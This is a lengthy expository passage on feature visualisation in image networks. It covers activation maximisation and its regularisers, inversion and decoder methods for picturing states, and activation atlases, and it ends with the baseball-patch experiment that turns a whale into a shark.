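A low score would be harder to interpret, since the judges might miss a real connection, as researchers did for years with the V shape. Retraining the network from different random starts would avoid this problem, because nobody has to name the connection. If cats and car fronts share a unit because of their shape, they should often share one in the new networks too. Under superposition, many pairings work almost equally well, so most should change from run to run. Some could still recur, because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and those features are the same in every run. Researchers would need to compare the recurring pairs with other pairs of features that occur together just as rarely.

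Another test would be to record what each unit responds to throughout training. If recursive generalisation is right, a new response should begin close to an existing one, as "diy" did to "iy". Under superposition, it could appear anywhere. Researchers would have to predict the next response from an early version of the network before looking at later ones, so that they don't find a link only in hindsight.

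Researchers can also measure interference directly. In the three-feature example, a cat and a car together reduce each other's estimates by half. If the real unit detects a V shape, a second V should not make later layers worse at detecting the first object. A convolutional network keeps a separate state for each position, so researchers could overlay images of the two objects and measure how well later layers still detect each one. Overlaying images makes detection harder for any network, so they would have to compare the results with those for overlaid pairs of objects that don't share a unit.

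## How is an image made that shows what a unit or a mixture responds to?

Activation maximisation makes an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels so that a chosen unit, or mixture of units, responds more strongly. Unlike testing with overlaid images, it doesn't require someone to guess first what the unit detects.

### The algorithm

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes:

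1. Fill an image *x* with random noise.
2. Run the network on it and read off the target activation, f(x).
3. Compute the gradient of f(x) with respect to the image. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives how fast the activation would rise if that value increased.
4. Take a small step in that direction, x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) trace activation maximization to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in 2009, and run it for 1,000 steps. The search finds a nearby peak in activation, which may not be the highest one, so the result can depend on the starting image.

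The target can be a unit, a channel or any direction. Write φ_p,i(x) for the activation of channel *i* at position *p*.

| Target | What the search maximises |
|---|---|
| One unit | φ_p,i(x) |
| One channel, at all positions | Σ_p φ_p,i(x) |
| A direction v, at one position | Σ_i v_i φ_p,i(x) |

For a single unit, the weight vector v has a 1 for that unit and 0 for every other. The same algorithm works for any mixture, because the gradient of a weighted sum of units is the same weighted sum of their gradients.

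In the four-pixel network, each unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so its gradient is just its list of weights. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the search gives:

| Target | Gradient for pixels 1 to 4 | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | pixels 1, 2 and 3 white: both bars |
| unit 2 | (0, −1, 1, 0) | pixel 3 white, pixel 2 black |
| unit 1 − unit 2 | (0.67, 1.33, −0.67, 0) | pixels 1 and 2 white, pixel 3 black: the top bar |
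| unit 1 + unit 2 | (0.67, −0.67, 1.33, 0) | pixels 1 and 3 white, pixel 2 black: the left bar |

Only the mixtures give a single bar. Pixel 4 keeps its random starting value in every row because neither unit depends on it. Pixel 1 also keeps its starting value when the target is unit 2. A viewer could easily mistake this leftover noise for something the target responds to.

The weights of a mixture can also come from data. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) fits a weighted combination of an image network's units to predict activity in small regions of the human brain, then synthesises images that maximise the predicted activity.

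### Why the plain method gives noise

In a real network, the plain algorithm produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If changing each value by 0.01 in the right direction adds only 0.0001 to the activation, all the changes together add 15, though each is too small to notice.

*Feature Visualization* links these patterns to *adversarial examples*, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. It says that nobody fully understands the patterns, but that they come partly from layers that shrink the image by pooling neighbouring positions or skipping some, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

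The patterns raise the activation as intended, but they don't occur in photographs, so they reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs. Researchers therefore restrict the search, and each restriction adds something to the image that did not come from the network.

### Smoothing, shifting and rotating

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for fine detail, so that the search maximises f(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty R. A common choice for R is *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods favour smooth surfaces but weaken real edges along with the noise, so the picture for a unit that detects fine stripes might show no stripes.

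Another remedy is to shift, rotate and resize the image at random before each step. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops doing so after a small shift, so the search favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes in size of up to 5%. The method can make a unit look more tolerant of such changes than it is. For example, if a unit responds only to lines at one precise angle, its picture may show a spread of angles.

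Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, describe a fault that remains after these remedies: the image contains repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. The gradient strengthens any ostrich already in the image, but it also draws new ones elsewhere. They reduced the repetition by updating the centre of the image for more steps than the edges. This adds the assumption that an image should show one central object. Most photographs in ImageNet, which their network was trained on, do show one, but a hidden unit may detect something else.

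### Optimising waves instead of pixels

We can also write an image in *Fourier* form, as a sum of waves that range from broad ones spanning the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. *Feature Visualization* recommends adjusting the waves instead of the pixels, and scaling them so that each step changes the broad waves more than the fine ones.

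For example, suppose the gradient for two neighbouring pixels is (1, −0.5), so a plain step brightens the first and darkens the second. We can instead write the pixels as 3*s* + *d* and 3*s* − *d*, where 3*s* is their shared brightness and *d* is half the difference between them. The 3 reflects how much more the shared part varies in photographs. The gradient is then 1.5 for both *s* and *d*. A step along it changes the pixels in the proportion 6 to 3, so both get brighter, and the activation still rises.

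Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured these correlations in the training photographs and rescaled the colours in the same way. The method adds the typical colours and smoothness of photographs by changing the path of the search, without changing how strongly the unit or mixture responds to any image. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it does more than save time. Without the rescaling, the images kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests the search was only slow, but the rescaling also reduced fine patterns when all the other remedies were off.

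### Fixing the strength of every wave

The Fourier method worked on older networks but often failed on newer ones, including *vision transformers*, which split an image into patches and combine information across them. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had much more energy in the fine waves than photographs do.

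Their method, MACO, prevents this. Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the search can still produce recognisable shapes. MACO also needs only two random alterations per step, cropping and added noise, while the Fourier method used about ten.

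MACO gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine detail, whatever the target, so a unit that responds to unusually fine texture can't get an unusually fine picture. Fel and colleagues accept that an informative picture may sometimes have to depart from the balance found in photographs.

In tests on 500 classes, MACO's images for a vision transformer were closer to real images of the class than the Fourier method's, with a distance score of 1,097 against 1,817. Six other classifiers recognised between 48% and 84% of the MACO images, against 25% to 62% of the Fourier ones. The tests covered only output classes, so they don't show that pictures of hidden units improved as much.

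Making the images more realistic also lowered the class score that the search was maximising. In a related network, the researchers removed the cropping, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas. The score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the distance from real images (FID) worsened from 211 to about 325.

### Learned image priors

A stronger restriction is to search only among images that another network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers *y*, called a code, into a realistic image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels, and maximises

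f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

where the second term keeps the code small. The results look almost like photographs, but the generator may have supplied the realistic parts.

To test whether the generator forces every picture to look normal, researchers trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. One classifier's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed the corresponding alteration, so it doesn't force them all to look normal. But the test involved large changes to output classes, and a generator could still add smaller details that the target does not depend on.

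The generator drew faces of people and animals badly, and image quality fell for networks whose design differed from the one it had learned from. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit, so a clear image is not evidence of a strong response.

More recent methods use diffusion models. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the words of a short text prompt until the images generated from it activate the chosen units. The prompt makes the result easy to interpret, but it limits the image to what a few words can specify, so the method may not be able to show a curve or texture that has no name.

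Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an information bottleneck and let the activation steer the diffusion model directly. Instead of the strongest image, they aim for a sample of images *x* with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is how common the image is among natural images, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the steering. With β = 1, an image with an activation of 3 is about 20 times as likely to appear as an equally common image with an activation of 0. The p(x) term favours common images, so the samples will also contain things that usually accompany the cause of the activation. The method has been applied to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model.

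### Matching real images instead of maximising

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising an activation. The method uses about 50 real images that represent the target, either photographs of a class or image patches that activate a hidden unit. It adjusts a new image until each channel's activations are spread over the same range of values as in the real images, though not necessarily at the same positions.

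To do this, they sort both sets of activations and match them by rank. If a channel's activations in the new image are (5, 0, 1) and the reference values are 0, 2 and 3, the new activations should move towards (3, 0, 2). An activation far above any in the references counts as an error, which discourages repeated fragments. For hidden units, they also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target, to keep out backgrounds that are merely common in the references.

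They then classified each picture with both the network it came from and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

| Network and judge | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, judged by itself | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, judged by CLIP | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| ViT-L-16, judged by itself | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-16, judged by CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% |

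CLIP classified real photographs correctly 65% to 69% of the time, so it recognises VITAL's pictures about as well as it recognises photographs. This is less surprising given that the method copies statistics from photographs of the class.

The low scores for MACO are harder to accept. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a similar network, but in Görgün and colleagues' test, ResNet50 recognised fewer than a third of the images made from its own classes. The two teams used different image sizes and optimisers, and Görgün and colleagues found that a higher resolution cut MACO's score to 2.1%. VITAL's advantage is probably real, but its size depends heavily on how well each team tuned the competing methods.

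### One unit, several kinds of image

A search for one image produces only one, even if the unit responds to several kinds of image. A bell pepper unit responds to both red and green peppers, and a single search may draw parts of both. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* separates these kinds before the search begins. It sorts the training photographs of a class into ten clusters with similar states in a late layer, averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster, and starts the search from that blurry average instead of noise. This gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. However, the colours and layout of these pictures come partly from the averaged photographs, and not only from what the unit responds to.

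The method worked less well for hidden units in the last layers. For one such unit, the search produced a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub wherever it started. For another, it produced a turtle wearing goggles, even when the starting image was an average of faces or cars. The photographs that activated this unit most included turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells and trucks. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether the unit mixed unrelated concepts or detected something the photographs shared, such as goggle-shaped curves. Cammarata's V shape resolves the same kind of ambiguity for the cat and car unit.

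A hybrid shows that a combination activates the unit strongly. It doesn't show whether the dog or the bathtub would do so alone. *Feature Visualization* offers a way to look for separate answers, which is to make several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image *a*, the researchers calculate a table G_a that records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. They then add a *diversity term* to the objective:

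−Σ_{a≠b} cos(G_a, G_b)

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so the term penalises images that use the same combinations of channels.

For one unit in InceptionV1, a single image suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, requiring the images to differ can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and can split things into unnatural groups. For a unit that responds to balls, the images did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

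### When the target is a mixture

An image that maximises the sum of two units' activations may not show what both units respond to. Suppose a pepper unit and a candle unit have activations of 20 and 0 for an image full of peppers, 0 and 12 for an image full of candles, and 9 and 5 for an image with some of each. The sums are 20, 12 and 14, so the search favours peppers alone.

Nguyen and colleagues met this problem when they used their generator to activate two units at once, and solved it by subtracting a multiple of the difference between the two activations. If the multiple is 1, the totals in the example become 0, 0 and 10, so the mixed image scores highest. But the target is then no longer a direction, because the penalty requires both units to be active, while a fixed weighted sum can be large when only one is.

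With the penalty, combining the units for a gazelle and a brambling (a small finch) produced a brambling with horns. A dining table and a brambling produced a bird sitting on a table, and a prison and candles produced a prison at night. These images show what can activate two units together, but they aren't evidence that the network represents the combination as a concept. For a plain direction, adding a diversity term would be a useful check, because it could show whether one unit's usual image is enough to score highly.

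*Feature Visualization* also moves gradually from one unit to another by maximising (1 − t)·f₁ + t·f₂ for several values of *t* between 0 and 1. The resulting images change smoothly, but this is weak evidence about the network itself, because the researchers added an objective that keeps lower-layer activations similar across the series and let the images share part of their Fourier description.

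### Hidden units in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, each patch has its own state, whose entries act as channels. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise one entry over all patches. Across the first five layers of ViT-B/16, their pictures progress from fine dots and stripes to larger, more organised patterns. But these entries belong to the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect individual axes to be meaningful than in a ReLU layer, so a good picture of one entry may still show an arbitrary mixture.

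A test with several units at once suggests that the choice of axes matters a great deal. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, found the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph. They used MACO to generate an image that maximised the sum of those units, then checked whether the classifier gave it the same label as the photograph. They repeated this with six entries of a sparse autoencoder.

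| Network | Six units | Six autoencoder entries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the transformers' low scores to features entangled across units, but the signs of the activations may also explain part of the gap. A unit with a negative activation supports a class if its weight for that class is also negative, so it can be among the top six. Maximising the sum then raises that unit's activation, which counts against the class. This can't happen in the ResNets, whose activations come after ReLU, and it should be rare in the autoencoder, which keeps only its largest entries. Giving such units a weight of −1 in the target would show how much of the gap is due to entanglement.

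### Synthetic images or photographs?

The simplest alternative to all these methods is to collect the photographs that activate a unit most. They contain no optimisation artefacts, they show the variety of things a unit responds to, and they can include weak activations as well as strong ones. (How much either kind of picture helps people is a question for a later section.)

Mowers and grass often appear together in photographs, so a photograph of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether the grass matters to the unit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in an image synthesised by their generator is evidence that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from photographs, so it might have drawn grass around any mower. The argument is stronger for an image made without a learned prior. Erasing the grass from a photograph and measuring the activation again would be a more direct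 check.

A list of top photographs also depends on the dataset and on where the list stops. Zhou and colleagues, who developed the activation-steered diffusion method, point out that when strong activations are rare, most images that pass a threshold only just pass it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. In a two-dimensional toy model, they compared a strict threshold with their gradual weighting at the same average activation. At the highest average activation they tested, the threshold distorted the original distribution more, with a distortion of 0.62 against 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

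Synthetic images can produce stronger responses than any image in a dataset. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an image optimised for a face-selective brain area produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a face did. The paper cautions that the stronger response does not make the image a face in any everyday sense.

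However, a synthetic image can also activate a unit less than ordinary photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images for 90 hidden units of ResNet50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A MACO image produced the stronger activation in about 26% of comparisons, a Fourier image in 31% and a VITAL image in 56%. Their doubtful settings for MACO may have lowered its figure, but the remedies for noise also reduce activation in order to make images more realistic. Researchers should print a synthetic image's activation beside it, along with the activations of the top photographs, because the picture alone doesn't show how strongly the unit responds to it.

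## How can a whole state be turned into a picture?

There are two ways to picture all the numbers in a state at once. One, called inversion, is to find an image whose state matches the given one. The other is to use the state's numbers as the weights of a mixture and run activation maximisation on that mixture.

### Searching for an image with the same state

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took the state Φ₀ that a layer produced for a photograph and searched for an image *x* that minimises

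‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

Here Φ(x) is the layer's state for *x*, and R is a penalty on unnatural images, mainly total variation. The search starts from random noise and follows the gradient, as in activation maximisation. Researchers still use this method. *Hypersolid* (2026) describes a version that compares the states by angle instead of distance and enlarges the image in stages from 28 to 224 pixels across.

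Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their states in every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. They measured the error as the distance between the states of the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average distance between the states of two different photographs. This error was rarely above 20%, and in the last layer it was 8.5%. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph but became fuzzier in later layers. Those from the *fully connected* layers at the end of the network, where every unit takes input from the whole image, showed similar parts in a different arrangement.

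A low error doesn't mean the image resembles the photograph, because very different images can have nearly the same state. When the researchers inverted late states of a flamingo photograph, they got several flamingos, or parts of flamingos, at different positions and sizes. Making the penalty a hundred times weaker reduced the error in the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%, but images made with a much weaker penalty barely resembled photographs, so the researchers chose its strength partly by eye.

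In the four-pixel network, the penalty sets the value of the pixel that the state leaves undetermined. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the state (1, −1) is only possible when pixels 1 and 2 are white and pixel 3 is black. Pixel 4 can have any value because neither unit depends on it, so its shade in the picture gives no information about the state. Without a penalty, it keeps its random starting value. With a penalty on squared differences between neighbours, it becomes grey, halfway between the white pixel above it and the black one beside it.

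Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects that such a search doesn't use the computation that produced the state. In one comparison, searches from three random starts matched the target state about equally well, but the resulting images had little in common with the original photograph. Shu's method works backwards from the state to the pixels through the same steps the network took for that photograph, applying a correction at each step. The result therefore depends on both the state and the photograph, which determines, for example, which ReLUs are on. The picture can suggest what the state captured from the photograph, but it doesn't prove that the state alone contains every detail shown.

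### Training a decoder

Instead of searching afresh for each state, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to turn states into images. They minimised the squared difference between its output and the original photograph. The best possible output for a state φ₀ is then

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀]

which is the average of all natural images that could have produced the state, weighted by how common they are. If those images agree about something, it appears sharply. If they disagree, it blurs, so the amount of blur indicates how much the layer has discarded.

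Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The error in the reconstructed image roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Even from the last layer, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of large objects, which were missing from Mahendran and Vedaldi's images of the same layers.

To check that the colours came from the state, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, and the decoded images changed colour to match. Removing the five largest activations in the last layer made little difference to the quality of the image, so most of the information was in the many small ones. This may explain why the search lost the colours, since it could get many small activations wrong and still have an error of 8.5%.

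They also altered states before decoding them. In the first two fully connected layers, setting every active unit to the same value hardly changed the image, so which units were active mattered far more than how strongly. They then activated one unit alone, with all the others set to zero. In the last layer, where each unit stands for a named class, the decoded image looked more like an average of all photographs of the class than a typical example. Some of these images were somewhat interpretable and others were not, even though all these units have known meanings. This is direct evidence that the picture of a lone active unit can be hard to interpret for reasons other than the unit's meaning.

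Researchers can also use decoders to compare networks. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared two related families of image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, and found that training on image-based tasks preserved much more of the image than training only to match images with text. They could also change the colours of a decoded image predictably by rotating its states, which suggests that patterns across many units represent colour.

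### Decoders that give several answers

An average is a poor picture when the images that fit a state are very different. If a state fits a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well, the average is a blur with two faint heads. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore modelled the discarded information separately. They first trained an autoencoder that keeps nearly everything about an image, then trained an *invertible network*, which can run in both directions without losing information, to convert the autoencoder's code into a list *v* of what the layer's state leaves out. To make a picture, they drew *v* at random from a bell curve, combined it with the state and decoded the result. Each new draw gives another image that fits the state.

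The benefit grows with depth, as expected if later layers discard more information. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the new images were only slightly more realistic than those from an earlier decoder that produces one image per state (an FID of 23.6 against 25.2). For the network's output, the FIDs were 27.4 and 352.6.

Diffusion models offer a simpler way to sample. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained a diffusion model that receives a state of 2,048 numbers at every noise-removal step. Starting from different random noise gives different images for the same state. They infer that the state contains the features all these images share, but not the ones that vary.

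Bordes and colleagues used this rule on networks that learn from unlabelled photographs by giving similar states to altered copies of the same image, such as a crop or a greyscale version. When they decoded the state of a greyscale photograph, every sample was grey, although many researchers had believed that the states no longer distinguished these alterations. The states also preserved the size of the object and the background colours. The greyscale status and the background colours disappeared only in a few extra layers that researchers normally throw away after training, and even those layers seemed to preserve the size of the object. Samples from those layers varied much more, and simple classifiers trained on the layers were about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

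The methods differ in how they fill in details that the state doesn't encode. Suppose pixel 4 is white in a random half of the four-pixel images. The encoder doesn't use that pixel, so the state for the top bar is still (1, −1).

| Method | Pixel 4 in the picture |
|---|---|
| Search without a penalty | Its random starting value |
| Search with a smoothness penalty | Grey, because its neighbours are white and black |
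| Decoder trained on squared error | Grey, because that is the average |
| Decoder that samples | White in about half of the pictures, black in the others |

Only the last method shows that the state doesn't determine pixel 4.

### How closely do the pictures match the state?

A standard check is to run the picture through the network and compare the resulting state with the target. Bordes and colleagues ranked 50,000 photographs by how close their states were to the state of each generated image. For DINO, a network trained without labels, the original photograph almost always came first, with an average rank of 1.00. For a network trained with labels, the average rank was 5.65, perhaps because such training gives photographs of the same class similar states.

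In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) decode the states at all positions of a layer together, which preserves the layout of the image. They attach a trainable network to an existing diffusion model and feed that network the states from just before the classifier averages them over all positions. For 10,000 photographs, they measured the cosine similarity between the states of the original and generated images and checked whether the classifier gave both images the same label. As a baseline, they generated images from the class names alone.

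| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Same top label, image made from the states | Correct top label, image made from the class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 81% | 72% |

The labels are weak evidence of a match, because an image made from the class name does about as well. The cosine similarities are also modest, since 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 52 degrees. Neukirch and colleagues describe the alignment as very good for the two newer networks, and the decoded images closely resemble the originals in layout and colour. The numbers are better evidence of a general resemblance than of accuracy in small details.

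A poor picture doesn't prove that the information is missing either. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the states over all positions before decoding, only 18% to 23% of the images got the same top label. But these classifiers choose their label from that average, so the average must contain enough information to identify the class, and the decoder failed to use it.

A search can also produce a good picture from a badly damaged state. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to states and then searched for matching images. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, they recovered the photograph almost perfectly even when the noisy state's correlation with the original was only 0.3. The search tolerates noise because it looks for the nearest state that an image can produce, and most of the noise probably points in directions that no image can match.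 So a clear picture from a search doesn't show that the state was ordinary. Diffusion models can be much less tolerant of unusual inputs, as the experiments with averaged latents showed.

### Telling the layer's content from the decoder's guess

The better a decoder models photographs, the better it can make up missing details. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes how this misled researchers who reconstruct what people see from brain scans. Shirakawa and colleagues showed that much of the realism in recent reconstructions came from the diffusion model. The brain signal might identify only a category, such as "aeroplane", and the model would generate a photorealistic aeroplane.

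Common quality scores don't detect invented details. FID, for instance, compares a set of pictures with a set of photographs, so an invented detail scores as well as a true one. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) makes a similar point about image restoration, where checking that an image closely matches the measurements doesn't directly test whether its visible details are true.

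Sampling several pictures helps, but it can miss details that the decoder guesses the same way every time. If pixel 4 were white in every training image that contained the top bar, a sampling decoder would always draw it white. The rule would then count pixel 4 as part of the state, although it does not affect the encoder's output. Dosovitskiy and Brox found a real case of this when they decoded HOG, SIFT and LBP, three older kinds of hand-designed image features. They computed all three from greyscale photographs, so the features contained no colour. The decoders still drew grass green and sky blue, and sometimes chose a wrong colour. The three decoders usually agreed, even on colour. Agreement between decoders trained on the same photographs is therefore weak evidence that a detail comes from the features.

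A better test is to change the detail in the input and decode again. If the decoded detail doesn't change too, the decoder is guessing it. Changing the apple's hue changed the hue of the decoded image, so the state contains hue. For the HOG pictures, multiplying every pixel of the input by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the result, so the decoder must have been inferring the brightness from other features.

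A similar test changes the state and keeps everything else fixed. Neukirch and colleagues weaken part of a state, then decode the original and altered states from the same random noise. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, warn that repeated noise removal still adds uncertainty about what the change in the state did. They instead use a decoder that rebuilds the image directly from the states of its patches, and compare the pictures it makes when one entry of a sparse autoencoder is turned down and when it is turned up.

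They tested whether such pictures are informative by asking a language model which of two new photographs would activate an entry more, a task where guessing would give 50% accuracy. On bird photographs with DINOv3 states, the model's accuracy was 66.3% when given the photographs that activated the entry most, and 68.2% when also given the decoded pictures. On ImageNet photographs, adding the pictures lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Photographs with low activations were more useful, raising accuracy to 73.0% for birds and 76.9% for ImageNet. The pictures add some information about fine distinctions, but less than ordinary photographs that lack the feature.

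### Using the state as a direction

The second way to picture a state is to treat it as a direction *v* and search for an image whose own state *h* has a large dot product with *v*. Unlike inversion, this ignores the length of *v*, so it produces a caricature of the state rather than a reconstruction. In the four-pixel network, a faint top bar might have the state (0.2, −0.2). A decoder would return the faint bar, but maximising the dot product gives a bar at full strength, because (0.2, −0.2) and (1, −1) have the same direction.

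The dot product alone has a weakness, because it can be large even if *h* points in quite a different direction from *v*. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore multiply it by the cosine of the angle between them, raised to a power *n*:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

For example, suppose the target is (1, 1), so both units should be equally active:

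| State of the candidate image | Dot product | Cosine | Product of the two (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 8 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The dot product alone would give the highest score to the first image, which activates only one of the units. The cosine alone can't distinguish the second image from the third, which barely activates either unit, but multiplying the dot product by the cosine gives the second image the highest score.

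Carter and colleagues also report that *whitening* the activation space can improve the pictures. Whitening rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction. Without it, directions in which all states vary a lot can dominate the search. One way to whiten is to replace the dot product h · v with hᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the table of covariances between units.

Suppose unit 1 responds to dogs and to grass, and unit 2 responds only to grass. A photograph containing an amount *d* of dog and *g* of grass then has the state (d + g, g), and a dog without grass has the state (1, 0). Maximising the dot product with (1, 0) raises unit 1, but an image of grass alone would do that too. If dogs and grass vary independently, whitening changes the target to a multiple of (1, −1). The dot product is then a multiple of (d + g) − g = d, so it depends only on the dog.

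Carter and colleagues say they don't fully understand why whitening helps. The example suggests one reason. In Kindermans and colleagues' terms, whitening turns a pattern into a filter, so the search favours what is distinctive about the state and cancels what usually accompanies it. The picture may therefore leave out things that were part of the state, such as grass.

### Activation grids and semantic dictionaries

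An *activation grid* applies this method to every position of a layer for one photograph. A layer with 14 by 14 positions gives 196 small pictures, each placed at the matching point in the photograph's layout. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows grids for InceptionV1, with edges in early layers and shapes and parts of objects in later ones. A grid shows where the network responded to something, but each picture may combine several things that the network detected at the same position.

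A *semantic dictionary* pairs each activation at a position with a picture of its unit, made by activation maximisation, and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. For one position in a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the top entries might be pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The pictures show differences that a label would hide. For instance, InceptionV1 has several units for floppy ears, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths and amounts of droop.

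A dictionary's unit pictures can be made once and reused for every photograph, whereas a grid needs new pictures each time. However, the picture of a polysemantic unit may show a cat when the photograph contains a car. Sorting units by activation size also favours those that are strongly active for almost every image. Dividing each activation by the unit's usual level would correct for that. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that a dictionary can use any set of directions, so a better set would give better pictures.

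### Activation atlases

Grids and dictionaries describe one photograph at a time. To get an overview of a whole layer, Carter and colleagues made maps they call *activation atlases*:

1. Run a million random ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1, and record the state at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
2. Use UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to place the million states on a flat map.
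3. Lay a grid over the map and average the states in each cell.
4. Make a picture of each average by treating it as a direction.

They label each cell with the class it supports most. To find that class, they estimate how much the state adds to each class's score by multiplying the state by the gradient of that score.

An atlas shows combinations of units that actually occur, which is its advantage over picturing every unit. Carter and colleagues compare units to letters and these combinations to words. In the atlas of a middle layer called mixed4c, one region shows animal heads, which give way to fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and water. Sand and water are in separate places in this atlas, and both support the class "sandbar". In the last layer's atlas, some cells combine them.

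### The whale, the baseball and the shark

The best evidence that an atlas can reveal something useful is that Carter and colleagues used one to predict a mistake the network would make. They compared the states that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", and one of the shark pictures looked like the red stitching on a baseball. In the atlas of the last layer, the matching cell also supported several kinds of ball, most of all "baseball". They suggested that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

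If so, adding a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top label to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

Invented scores show how one shared detector could cause both changes. Suppose the original photograph scores 10 for whale, 8 for shark and 0 for baseball. The shark score is close to the whale score because both animals appear in the sea. Each unit of baseball adds 3 to the shark score and 6 to the baseball score.

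| Size of the baseball | Whale | Shark | Baseball | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | whale |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 6 | shark |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 24 | baseball |

To see whether this example was just lucky, the researchers tested ten patches for each of several pairs of classes, on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about two in five photographs, or about half when the researchers chose the best size and corner. They also tested patches of random noise, to check that the patches weren't working simply by covering part of the original object.

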